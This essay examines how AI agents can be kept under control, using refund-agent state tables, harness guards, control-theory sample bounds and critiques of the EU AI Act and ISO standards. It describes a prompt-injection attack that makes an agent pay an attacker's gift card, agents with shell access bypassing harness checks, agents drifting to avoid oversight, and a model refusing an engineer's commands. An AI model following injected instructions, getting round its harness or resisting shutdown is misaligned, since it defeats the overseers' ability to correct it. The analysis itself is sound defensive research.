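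Wang and Wei used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini to test two kinds of intervention on simulated household tasks. One halts the agent, and the other adds a warning to its prompt and lets it continue.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
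| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest threshold removed almost all unsafe outcomes, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. The warning produced fewer unsafe outcomes than halting at 0.5, and the agent completed more tasks. This result is awkward for the middle position because the model may ignore a warning, so only the halting rows show control as TS 8200 defines it. A company could keep more tasks going by using the alert to call a person instead of ending the run. The design allows this, but these tests did not measure it.

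The probabilities are also rough. Wang and Wei ran each task 30 times, but a formal guarantee of an error of at most 0.1, with 95% confidence, would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task.

Many customer service rules depend on facts already in a database, so enforcing them requires fewer probabilities. Sankar and colleagues wrote rules for retail, airline and telecom agents in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that their software allows a tool call only if it satisfies the rules. In one of their examples, a retail agent follows an instruction hidden in a tool's output and tries to bill an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The software blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed.

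Without the guard, agents based on five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, but with it they executed none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only refused calls. When it also reported which rule a call had broken, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded rate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a different rule language on the same benchmark and also preserved task success.

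### A refund agent

Suppose the rental company also uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has three tools, which let it look up a booking, write to the customer and request a refund. Only the harness holds the key to the company's account with its payment provider. The harness sends a refund request to the provider if the booking belongs to the customer, the amount is no more than the booking's price, and the money goes back to the original card. Refunds above €100 also need a manager's approval. The designer defines seven states.

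| State | What the harness has recorded | Safe? | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | No request is open | Yes | Customer writes → checking |
| Checking | A request is open, and no money has moved for it | Yes | Refund passes the rules → paying; refund needs approval → awaiting approval; refund breaks another rule → checking |
| Awaiting approval | The harness is holding a refund | Yes | Manager approves → paying; manager rejects → checking; manager takes over → with manager |
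| Paying | The provider has the refund order but has not replied | No | Provider confirms → refunded; provider declines → checking; no reply → paying |
| Refunded | The provider has confirmed the refund | Yes | Case closes → waiting |
| With manager | A person is handling the case, and the agent can only read | Yes | Manager returns the case → checking; manager closes it → waiting |
| Stopped | The harness refuses every tool call | Yes | Engineer restarts the run → checking |

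*Checking* is safe only because every route from it to the company's money passes through the harness's rules. *Paying* is unsafe because its outcome is uncertain. A stop leads to *stopped* from every state except *paying*, when the harness can only refuse new calls and wait for the provider's reply. Sankar and colleagues therefore record a reservation before each payment call. If the provider never replies, the reservation remains, so the agent cannot pay the same refund again by retrying.

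As with the migration agent, a tester can check the table without the model by running a short script that requests a refund in every state.

The company then divides the control points between a support manager, who decides what a customer should receive, and an engineer, who contains faults.

| Control point | Support manager | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a held refund | Yes | No |
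| Take over or return a case | Yes | No |
| Cancel a refund before the provider pays it out | Yes | No |
| Pause one run | Yes | Yes |
| Limit the number of refunds per hour | No | Yes |
| Withdraw the payment key from the harness | No | Yes |
| Stop all runs | No | Yes |

Each column is a span of control. An engineer who notices fifty refunds in a minute cannot judge whether the customers deserve them, but can limit the rate, withdraw the key or stop all runs. These options give the company the graduated intervention that Bengio and colleagues recommend. The manager can reverse a refund only until the provider pays it out. After that, the company has to ask the customer to return the money.

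Suppose a customer asks for €240 for a cancelled rental. The harness holds the refund, and the manager decides to take over the case. Until then, the controller is the program in the harness that applies the rules. This program removes the agent's ability to write or request refunds in this case and releases the case's control points. The manager then engages control by confirming the takeover on screen. If the manager could act before the agent lost its access, both might refund the customer. If the manager never confirms, the refund stays on hold and the customer waits, which is a drawback of the transfer.

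The manager also needs to know what has happened so far. The harness should provide this from its own record, because the agent's summary could repeat the mistake that led to the escalation. The permission gate in *NOMOS* (2026) likewise relies on facts from tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims.

### Adding a shell

Suppose the company gives the agent a shell to convert photographs of damaged vehicles. The shell runs on the same machine as the harness, with internet access and permission to read the file containing the payment key. The agent can now write a command that sends a refund request straight to the payment provider.

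Six of the seven rows fail, and only *paying* keeps its label, because it was already unsafe. *Checking* and *awaiting approval* are no longer safe, because money may have moved without the harness recording it. *With manager* fails because the agent can do more than read. *Refunded* may be followed by a second payment that the harness never checked. *Waiting* and *stopped* fail if an earlier command started a program that is still running in the background.

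Checking the text of each command is a poor remedy. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in their paper on *Sapien*, a Google system for enforcing rules on agents. A tool for sending money shows the recipient and amount in its arguments, but checking a tool that runs any Python program would require analyzing the program itself. In their tests on long tasks, they denied all agents the general Python tool and required rules to limit which terminal commands an agent could run. Sankar and colleagues block commands whose effects their software cannot model. Their guarantee assumes that every consequential tool call passes through the guard and that the guard receives accurate information about the environment.

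The rental company could instead run the shell in an isolated container with no internet access and no payment key. The agent could still convert photographs, and all seven rows would hold again. This works because a refund agent hardly needs a shell. A coding agent does most of its work through one, so its designer has to rely much more on permissions. How far permissions can limit an open-ended set of actions is a separate question.

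### What a short list of states can hide

Critics object that a coarse list of states can hide an important difference, even without a shell. For example, a customer with a €300 booking asks for a €75 refund four times, and the harness pays each time because €75 is below both €100 and the booking's price. The run is in *checking* for every request, so the label doesn't distinguish the fourth from the first, and the company refunds the full €300 without anyone approving it.

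Wang and Wei acknowledge that their method can estimate risk wrongly if the predicates omit something from earlier in the run, because a Markov chain treats all runs in the same state alike. More data would not fix this, because their guarantees cover errors in estimating the probabilities but not a poor choice of states.

However, a state can include data as well as a name. If the harness records the total *R* already refunded on a booking, it can compare *R* plus the new amount with both limits. The second request then brings the total to €150 and goes to the manager. The list still has seven names, but *checking* with *R* = 0 and *checking* with *R* = 75 now lead to different transitions. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps such a record for customer-service agents and checks it before any call that changes data. On average, agents using this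 method completed tasks more reliably than agents that had to reconstruct the facts from the prompt.

Tiffany and colleagues generalise the idea. For each task, a separate language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a policy, which the software turns into a finite state machine. Each state includes the values that earlier tool calls returned. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then make payments only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the list.

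They assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent and checked whether the policy still permitted the attack. On a benchmark of short tasks, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On the full set of longer tasks, the policies ruled out 65% and the list 32%. The agents completed almost as many tasks with a policy as without one.

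Remembered data does not prevent every failure. In over 80% of the attacks that still succeeded on each benchmark, telling good behaviour from bad required understanding the meaning of a text, which a fixed rule cannot do. The refund agent has the same weakness. Two customers each ask for €80 because the brakes on a rented bicycle failed, and one of them is lying. The bookings, amounts and cards are in order, so the harness records the same state for both and pays both. The company could lower the limit so that a manager reviews these claims, but the manager would then have to read many more honest claims to find the false one.

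## The view that the framework does not fit open-ended agents

Sceptics see the assumptions that the standards and the AI Act make about the systems they cover as a deeper problem than false refund claims. They object that the rules assess the wrong unit, that agents change after the assessment, and that TS 8200's definition of a safe state excludes agents. Some researchers go further and argue that nobody can guarantee control over general systems, or that fully autonomous ones should not be built.

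Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, identify three premises behind the AI Act: a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and responsibility can be divided among distinct actors. They consider these premises workable for many conventional systems but brittle for agents. They agree with the European Commission that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they doubt whether its rules work when applied to agents.

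### A bounded system with one reviewer

According to Nannini and colleagues, the legislature drafted Article 14 with "a relatively bounded system in mind". A credit-scoring service, for example, produces a score that a bank employee accepts or overrides.

Suppose a recruitment agent starts one sub-agent to read CVs, another to search for public information about the candidates and a third to write a shortlist. The recruiter sees only the shortlist. If the search sub-agent confuses a candidate with someone of the same name, the mistake appears there as a plausible sentence about the candidate's past. The recruiter can override the shortlist but, without seeing the search results, has no reason to.

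Nannini and colleagues make a narrower criticism of ISO/IEC 42105, the draft guidance on human oversight, which is that it is only informative and does not treat compound agentic systems as a unit of analysis. They also found no publicly announced project specifically on agent architectures in SC 42, the committee behind TS 8200. ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, has a similar gap. Organisations following it should identify everyone a system affects directly or indirectly, but the candidate's namesake might appear in an assessment of the search sub-agent and not in one of the recruitment agent, whose stated purpose is to rank applicants.

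They propose research in three fields as a remedy. Engineers would define what counts as a meaningful intervention point in a multi-agent workflow and design architectures that guarantee such points. Lawyers would establish whether Article 14 permits oversight through later audits or general supervision, or whether it needs amending. Researchers in human-computer interaction would develop and validate measures of how well people oversee several agents, since existing measures concern single outputs. Until that evidence exists, a standard for such oversight would contain requirements that nobody can verify. This is a strong objection to writing detailed rules now, but it does not show that such rules are impossible.

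Safety engineers already have a method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), that does not depend on a single system and a single reviewer. It starts from a control structure, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines as a hierarchical model made up of feedback loops. Analysts list the instructions each controller can give and ask when giving, omitting or mistiming one would create a hazard.

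*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to an AI model that writes code and runs shell commands at a company. One of the instructions is a software engineer's command to kill a running instance. It is hazardous for the engineer to omit this command when the model no longer responds in the chat, to give it only after the model has refused several commands, or to kill an instance that is working normally. The paper also treats the model as a controller whose instructions are shell commands, so an analyst could add sub-agents in the same way. The method identifies where control could fail, but someone still has to test whether the engineer would notice the refusals in time.

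The car industry has a comparable problem. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". This definition cannot apply directly to a car that drives without an attentive person. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the concept to include the vehicle's own fallback capability and how predictable its behaviour is to others. The proposal is not part of the standard, but it shows that engineers can redefine controllability when its assumption about the overseer is wrong. A similar revision for agents would be harder, because a program with shell access can take far more kinds of action than a car.

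### Agents that change in use

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how an agent acts while it is in use, without anyone releasing a new version. Nannini and colleagues mention memory that builds up across sessions, unforeseen ways of combining tools, and strategies for avoiding oversight. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, can stay the same throughout.

Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on the candidates that recruiters reject. Let π(*a* | *c*, *m*) be the probability that it takes action *a*, given the current context *c* and its stored memory *m*. Before release, the provider tests the agent with an empty memory, *m*₀. After 90 days, the agent's memory is *m*₉₀. The function π has not changed, but the agent may now act differently in the same context. If recruiters happened to reject several people with career breaks, it might start ranking such candidates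 lower.

The provider could test for this by giving the agent 100 comparable CVs with career breaks at each date. If the agent shortlists 40 candidates before release and 36 after 90 days, the difference has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. A fall to 22 would be almost three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the provider would still not know the cause. To find out whether the memory was responsible, it would have to repeat the test with the old memory restored, which is possible only if it saved a copy.

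Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to keep replayable versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules. Without these, they argue, a provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation. They cite a study by Rath, which found that drift in multi-agent systems is measurable but nonlinear, and that current monitoring is not designed to detect it.

Drift is also hard to fit into the law because there may be no particular day on which the system changed. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before release and a new one after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining the model on data from its use may count, but choosing among documented tools does not if the provider foresaw and tested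 it.

Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but a provider may be able to limit a system's drift without predicting how it will drift. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, offers a test for software changes, but its drafters had discrete updates in mind. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

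They therefore conclude that some high-risk agents cannot meet the Act's requirements. A provider that can neither show that an agent stays within the assessed limits nor detect when it leaves them cannot demonstrate adequate oversight, accuracy, robustness or logging. In April 2026 they described this as the current legal position, but it will have practical force only once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

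The conclusion applies only to untraceable drift. A provider could save regular snapshots, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment and reassess the agent when the difference exceeds a set threshold. The provider could also erase the memory after each run, which would remove this source of drift but also any benefit of keeping the memory.

Fixed rules in the harness do not drift either. The refund agent's €100 limit is the same on day 90 as on day one, whatever the agent remembers. But no comparable rule determines whether a ranking of job applicants is fair. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that assess people, and several of the Act's high-risk uses involve such assessments.

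An assessment can also become unreliable because the agent's surroundings change. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. A later one, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The good result in Anthropic's offices did not predict how the system would perform at the newspaper, though this is not evidence of drift, since the customers were different and the system need not have changed.

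It is too early to tell whether The Future Society is right to forecast that technical standards will not fully address agents, because most of the standards are unfinished. Two of its staff, Gardhouse and Oueslati, argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They urge the Commission to ensure that the drafters address agents explicitly. One of their examples is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. No single answer is correct, so it is unclear what accuracy would mean for this agent. A provider could still detect a change in the agent's decisions, but might not be able to tell whether they had become worse.

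### Uncertain states

A sceptic can also argue that an agent is unsafe throughout its run under the definitions in ISO/IEC TS 8200, which count uncertain states as unsafe. The agent's state is always uncertain, on this argument, because nobody can predict a model's next output, and after several hundred tool calls there may be nobody who knows exactly what the agent has changed.

This argument depends on confusing uncertainty about the agent's present state with uncertainty about its future behavior. The refund agent is in the *waiting* state when the harness has recorded that no request is open, even though nobody knows what the model will write next. The premise does hold if the harness cannot determine the present state, for example because a command from the agent's shell may still be running in the background.

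The sceptic can reply that a safe state must not "lead to" unwanted consequences either. If this means that no possible sequence of events may end in harm, then any state that can lead to an unsafe state is also unsafe. *Waiting* can lead to *checking*, *paying* and then a refund for the customer who lied about the brakes. Even *stopped* can lead to that refund if an engineer restarts the run, so on this reading all seven of the refund agent's states are unsafe.

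By the same reasoning, the driving assistant's *standby* state is unsafe, because the driver can switch to *assisting* and the car can then crash. Almost every useful machine would fail this test. ISO/IEC asks designers to sort states into safe and unsafe, which would be pointless if nearly all of them were unsafe. The literal reading is too strict to use, and it shows nothing specific to agents.

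A designer could instead consider only the harm that might occur before the controller can next intervene. Let *h*(*s*) be the probability of harm from state *s* during that time, and call *s* safe if *h*(*s*) ≤ ε, where ε is a small risk that the company accepts. The literal reading allows no risk of harm, however far in the future. Wang and Wei's household agents completed few tasks under the strictest halting threshold, and they would probably complete even fewer under a stricter rule.

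Other safety documents also use weaker definitions. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a fail-safe state as one that keeps damage as low as possible. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch off, but a moving driverless vehicle may need to slow down gradually and send warnings. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a state can count as a hazard because of what it may lead to when combined with other conditions, so engineers can reduce the danger by changing those conditions. For an open-ended agent, however, the company would have to choose ε and estimate *h*(*s*) without a list of everything the agent might do.

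An agent can also be in an unsafe state without being out of control in the standard's sense. The refund agent, for example, is briefly in the unsafe state *paying* during every refund. But if the uncertainty prevents the controller from knowing enough to give the right instruction, the agent fails the first of the two conditions for controllability. An agent that works for six hours without leaving a usable record fails this condition, while one whose harness records every transaction may meet it.

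### The undecidability argument

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue mathematically that people could not contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Their argument uses the halting problem, which shows that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever.

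The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program Harm(*R*, *D*) always finishes and correctly determines whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people.
2. Write another program, HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* finishes on *I*.
4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* finishes. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the program Harm cannot exist.

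The argument also applies to systems short of superintelligence, because the proof concerns arbitrary programs and an agent with a shell can write and run programs in a general-purpose language. Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke Rice's theorem, which extends the result to other properties of what programs do. For example, no checker can determine for every possible program whether it will ever delete a customer record.

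But their definition of containment is demanding, because it requires a control strategy to block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. An engineer can accept a strategy that also blocks some harmless actions. The harness can allow only actions that the company considers acceptable and that software can recognise. It does not have to solve the halting problem, because it never has to judge an arbitrary program. Sankar and colleagues' guard works this way.

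A time limit also changes the problem. If the harness stops every program after *N* steps, a checker can in principle find out whether *T* finishes within that limit by running it in isolation for *N* steps, though this may take a lot of computation. Defining harm precisely enough for software to recognise it is harder. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that people already have a perfectly reliable set of control strategies. The difficulty matters for the refund agent because its payment program may finish in a second and still pay the customer who lied.

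Controllability also does not require a prediction about every program. The engineer can withdraw the refund agent's payment key without knowing what the agent would have done next. *Position* (2026) similarly defines controllability by whether higher-priority signals can reliably constrain, interrupt, override or redirect an AI system while it runs. The system must also work normally when no such signal is active, so a company could not satisfy the definition by blocking everything. A controller still has to recognise when to intervene, and do so before the harm occurs.

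Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted to cases that engineers can check, because it would need general programming languages and information about the whole state of the world. They accept that formal verification, which proves that a program has certain properties, works for restricted programs such as those used in train scheduling.

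For ordinary agents, this matters mainly when the task needs a shell, as coding does. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that the programs are safe. They do not think the same confidence would obviously be justified for a superintelligence. The proof shows that no checker can be right in every case, but it does not estimate how often a particular company's controls will fail.

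### The case against full autonomy

If control depends on restrictions, one could conclude that nobody should build agents without them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, using five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the model determines | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program proceeds | People |
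| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | People decide how functions work; the system decides when to use them |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | People decide what functions do; the system decides how to use them |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | People decide which functions exist; the system decides which to use, when and how |
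| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

They reviewed research, products, industry surveys and news articles, and compared the benefits and risks of greater autonomy for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grew with autonomy, but so did many risks. They argue that people write safeguards for a limited set of situations, but an agent that creates its own code can start processes those safeguards don't cover. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems that people still partly control.

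The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident supports having a person check before an irreversible decision, but it has little bearing on whether a program should be allowed to write code. The paper's review of risks and benefits is also qualitative and does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

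Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that fully autonomous systems could help people understand intelligence, solve global problems or create large economic gains. They reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence. An opponent could answer that waiting for human decisions would sacrifice some of these benefits, but that concerns how much control to keep and would not show that an agent needs none.

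It is less clear which agents they want to prevent. In the table, any agent that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include the coding agents that companies already use. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a container with no internet access and no production credentials would be fully autonomous by the first definition but not by the second.

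The second definition fits better with their recommendations, which include reliable ways to override agents and methods for verifying that agents cannot override human constraints. It also brings them close to the view that controls must be external to the model. An agent could then write its own code, as long as it could not change its container's limits or obtain credentials the company had withheld.

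## Whether an agent's state can be observed and steered

A container can keep an agent off the internet, but it doesn't show the state of the agent's work. The three views disagree most about whether anyone can know that state. If the existing standards already cover agents, a few named states such as *reading* and *changing data* should be enough to describe it. If control must sit in the harness, the software around the model, then the harness's record has to contain everything a controller needs. Sceptics expect both the named states and the record to miss something that affects what the agent does next. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, provides exact definitions for testing these claims.

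### Reachable, controllable and observable

Control theory describes a system by its state, inputs and outputs. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Inputs are what the controller does, and outputs are what the controller can measure. A state is reachable from another if some sequence of inputs leads to it. A system is controllable if every state is reachable from every other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the inputs and watches the outputs for a finite time can work out its starting state. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) also defines output controllability, the ability to reach any desired output rather than any internal state.

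The driving assistant is both controllable and observable. Pressing the button twice, waiting ten seconds and taking the wheel leads from *standby* through the other three states and back, so every state can be reached from every other. An engineer who sees only one light, which is on while the system steers, can identify the starting state by checking the light at the start, after ten seconds, and again after the driver presses the button. The light is off, off, on if the car began in *standby*, and on, off, off if it began in *handover*. It stays on if the car began in *assisting* and stays off if it began in *stopped*.

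ISO/IEC TS 8200 lists "state observability" in its scope, but its requirement differs from the one in control theory. If an engineer discovers that a car was in *handover* only after it has stopped, it is too late to alert the driver. The car's state still counts as observable in control theory, but TS 8200 requires the controller to learn enough to control the system.

TS 8200 is less demanding in other respects. Its states are the ones the designer has named, and a stop button counts as a control point even though it leads to only one of them. It also covers the resources control uses and its side effects, which the mathematical definition ignores. An agent could therefore meet one definition and fail the other. For example, there may be a prompt that would make the migration agent repair every half-moved record, which would make the repaired database reachable, but the rental company can't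 use that prompt if nobody knows it.

### Dialogue as a control process

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the growing research that treats language models as systems of this kind. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Apple, is the most direct attempt to measure their controllability. It treats a conversation with a model as a control process in which each turn is a time step. The state is the opening text at first, and afterwards whatever the model has just generated. The input is the user's next prompt. A readout then turns the generated text into a measurement, such as its length or formality.

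If *f* stands for the model and *g* for the readout, the process is

*x*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ₋₁, …, *x*₀; *u*ₜ₋₁, …, *u*₀), *y*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the state at turn *t*, *u*ₜ the user's input and *y*ₜ the measurement. In one of their conversations, the user asked for a story that was 25.65% formal. The model wrote a sentence that a separate scoring model rated at 12.27%. The user reported this score and asked again, and the next sentence scored 25.24%.

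The reachable set contains every measurement that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting state:

*R*(*x*₀, *U*, *t*) = { *y* : there are inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ₋₁ in *U* for which *y*ₜ = *y* }.

Here *U* is the set of inputs available to the user. The model is controllable on a set of measurements *Y*′ if there is a turn *t* at which *R*(*x*₀, *U*, *t*) = *Y*′ for every starting state *x*₀. This is output controllability because it concerns only what the readout measures.

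A single awkward opening could make a model fail this test, so Cheng and colleagues use a weaker version. A measurement belongs to the α-controllable set if it is reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting states. In their example, there are four possible openings, and the requests are for sentences of one to ten words. If exactly three of the four openings can lead to lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8, those lengths form the α-controllable set for α = 0.25.

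### How many samples a test needs

Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues sample inputs at random and record the measurements that result. They group continuous measurements into bands, which gives a finite number of possible outcomes. Their bound on the number of samples for one starting state is

*m* ≥ max( *N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*) ).

*m* is the number of independent samples and *N* the number of possible outcomes. *p* is the smallest probability that still matters, so the test may overlook any outcome that occurs less often than that. δ is the accepted probability that the sample misses at least one outcome that does matter. (It has nothing to do with the transition function δ of a finite state machine.)

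The bound can be derived without knowing how the model works. If an outcome has a probability of at least *p*, one sample misses it with probability at most 1 − *p*, and all *m* samples miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. There are at most *N* such outcomes, so the probability of missing at least one of them is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. Setting this to at most δ and solving for *m* gives the second term of the bound. The first term is needed because *m* samples can cover at most *m* outcomes.

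With ten outcomes, *p* = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95) ≈ 103.3, so the test needs 104 samples. With a million outcomes, *p* has to be much smaller, because at *p* = 0.05 no more than 20 outcomes could be frequent enough for the test's guarantee to cover them. If *p* is one in a million and δ is still 0.05, the bound is about 16.8 million samples. The table adds three cases closer to the rental company's agents.

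| What the test distinguishes | *N* | *p* | δ | Samples for one starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 72 |
| The migration agent's five states | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90 |
| Ten bands of formality | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 104 |
| Safe and unsafe, including events as rare as 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 36,887 |
| A million different outcomes | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | About 16.8 million |

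Cheng and colleagues checked the bound on a small model, Gemma3-4B, by comparing repeated tests with a reference sample of 10,000 responses. About 40 samples would have been enough where the bound required 104. The bound is therefore somewhat higher than necessary, but the largest case would be impractical even with a similar reduction. If each of its 16.8 million samples were a one-minute agent run, a single machine would need 32 years.

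An agent with a shell has far more than a million possible outcomes, and the bound always requires at least as many samples as outcomes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly and recommend grouping the outcomes, for instance into "safe" and "unsafe". A designer who chooses states under TS 8200 also groups outcomes. Anyone who thinks the existing standards are sufficient can point to the second row of the table, where 90 runs are enough for the migration agent.

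But grouping doesn't make rare events easier to find. An agent that deletes the backups once in 10,000 runs would probably pass a 90-run test. The guarantee also holds only for the chosen inputs, starting states and readout, so a company that samples its customers' ordinary requests learns little about what an attacker could make the agent do.

Each starting state tested needs its own set of sampled conversations. The number of starting states *k* must be at least log(εδ*꜀*)/log(1 − α), where ε limits the error in the estimated controllable set and δ*꜀* is the part of the total error probability allotted to this step. With ten outcomes, α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and an overall confidence of 95%, one workable choice is 64 starting states with 198 samples each, or 12,672 conversations.

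### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested three language models with three to four billion parameters. In the main task, the user requested a random level of formality between 0 and 1 and had five turns to get it. After each miss, the feedback included the requested and measured levels. The researchers counted a level as controllable if the model could come within 0.1 of it from at least 90% of the starting states.

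Without examples in the first prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot, moving from too informal to too formal, although they received feedback on how far off they were. Results for other tasks, also with five examples, were uneven.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
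|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not fully controllable | Fully controllable | Fully controllable |
| An odd or even number | Not fully controllable | Fully controllable | Not fully controllable |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Less than 80% of lengths | Less than 80% of lengths | 80% of lengths |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% of the range | 7% of the range | 61% of the range |

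No model did best on every task, so success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Larger models did better. When Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable range of formality grew with size. Without examples, however, even the largest version missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

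A model that can produce an output may also fail to produce it on request. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, could produce the full range of colour saturation, but an image's saturation had almost no correlation with what the user had asked for. The models were controllable in the formal sense, because some request produced each level of saturation. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured calibration, which is how closely the output follows the request. A person trying to stop an agent needs calibration, because the instruction "stop" has to make the agent stop, not just put it in some state it can reach.

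### What tests on text leave out

These experiments give good reason to doubt that prompts alone can control an agent. Even with favourable feedback, small models often failed at simple tasks. But the tested models are much weaker than those behind commercial agents in late 2026, and a formality score differs in several ways from the outcome of an agent run.

The readout uses only text. An agent may write that it has refunded €80 when the payment provider has received no refund order or has received two. A useful readout would have to query the booking database and the payment provider, and might have to wait for a pending payment to finish.

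Text also allows repeated attempts. If a story is too formal, it does no harm and the user can ask for another. But if the migration agent deletes the wrong table on its first turn, it may no longer be able to reach the right state by turn five.

A larger reachable set is not always better, either. The rental company wants *stopped* to be reachable from every state, but it wants a refund to an attacker's card to be unreachable. Sampling can directly support a claim that a state is reachable, since one success shows it, but it can never fully establish that a state is unreachable, because an outcome that never appeared may just be rare under the sampled prompts. The refund agent's harness offers stronger assurance by refusing every payment to a card other than the original one.

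That harness also shows the main limit of the experiments as evidence against the middle view: they use only prompts, although Cheng and colleagues' definition of an input covers any intervention. When an engineer withdraws the payment key, the instruction does not pass through the model, so the model's difficulty with formality does not matter. The results do matter for instructions that only the model can carry out, such as "be more cautious with claims about faulty brakes".

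### Whether the text reveals the state

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines observability. It defines a language model's state as the text in its context window. The model also computes internal numbers, called activations, as it processes that text, but the text and the fixed weights determine them.

An observer who sees only the output of a deterministic model can provably reconstruct part of its state. After the model generates *t* tokens (words or parts of words), the observer knows the last *t* tokens in the context window, and once the output fills the window, the observer knows the whole state. An observer who can also see the starting text knows the whole state from the start. But if the provider adds a hidden system prompt, several different internal histories can produce the same visible output, and the user cannot tell which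 one occurred.

This lends some support to the view that control belongs in the harness, because the harness assembles the prompt and normally has a copy of it. Codex's encrypted record of a compacted conversation is an exception. The proof does not show that a person could understand 200,000 tokens in time to intervene, as TS 8200 would require. It also assumes that the activations follow from the text the observer sees.

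### Four places where state is kept

An agent's state includes much more than the model's text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 paper by Google engineers Shah and Kathrotia, divides it among four stores. The *working context* is the current prompt and the server's cached calculations for it. *Session history* is the full transcript of the run, kept outside the prompt. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as the rental company's database. *Persistent memory* holds records that carry over from one run to the next.

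The harness moves information between these stores whenever the agent reads a file, saves a memory or hands work to a sub-agent. Shah and Kathrotia identify eight kinds of transfer and three ways they fail: a transfer may admit unchecked content, lose something while rewriting content, or restore an earlier state incompletely. They propose keeping approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot change.

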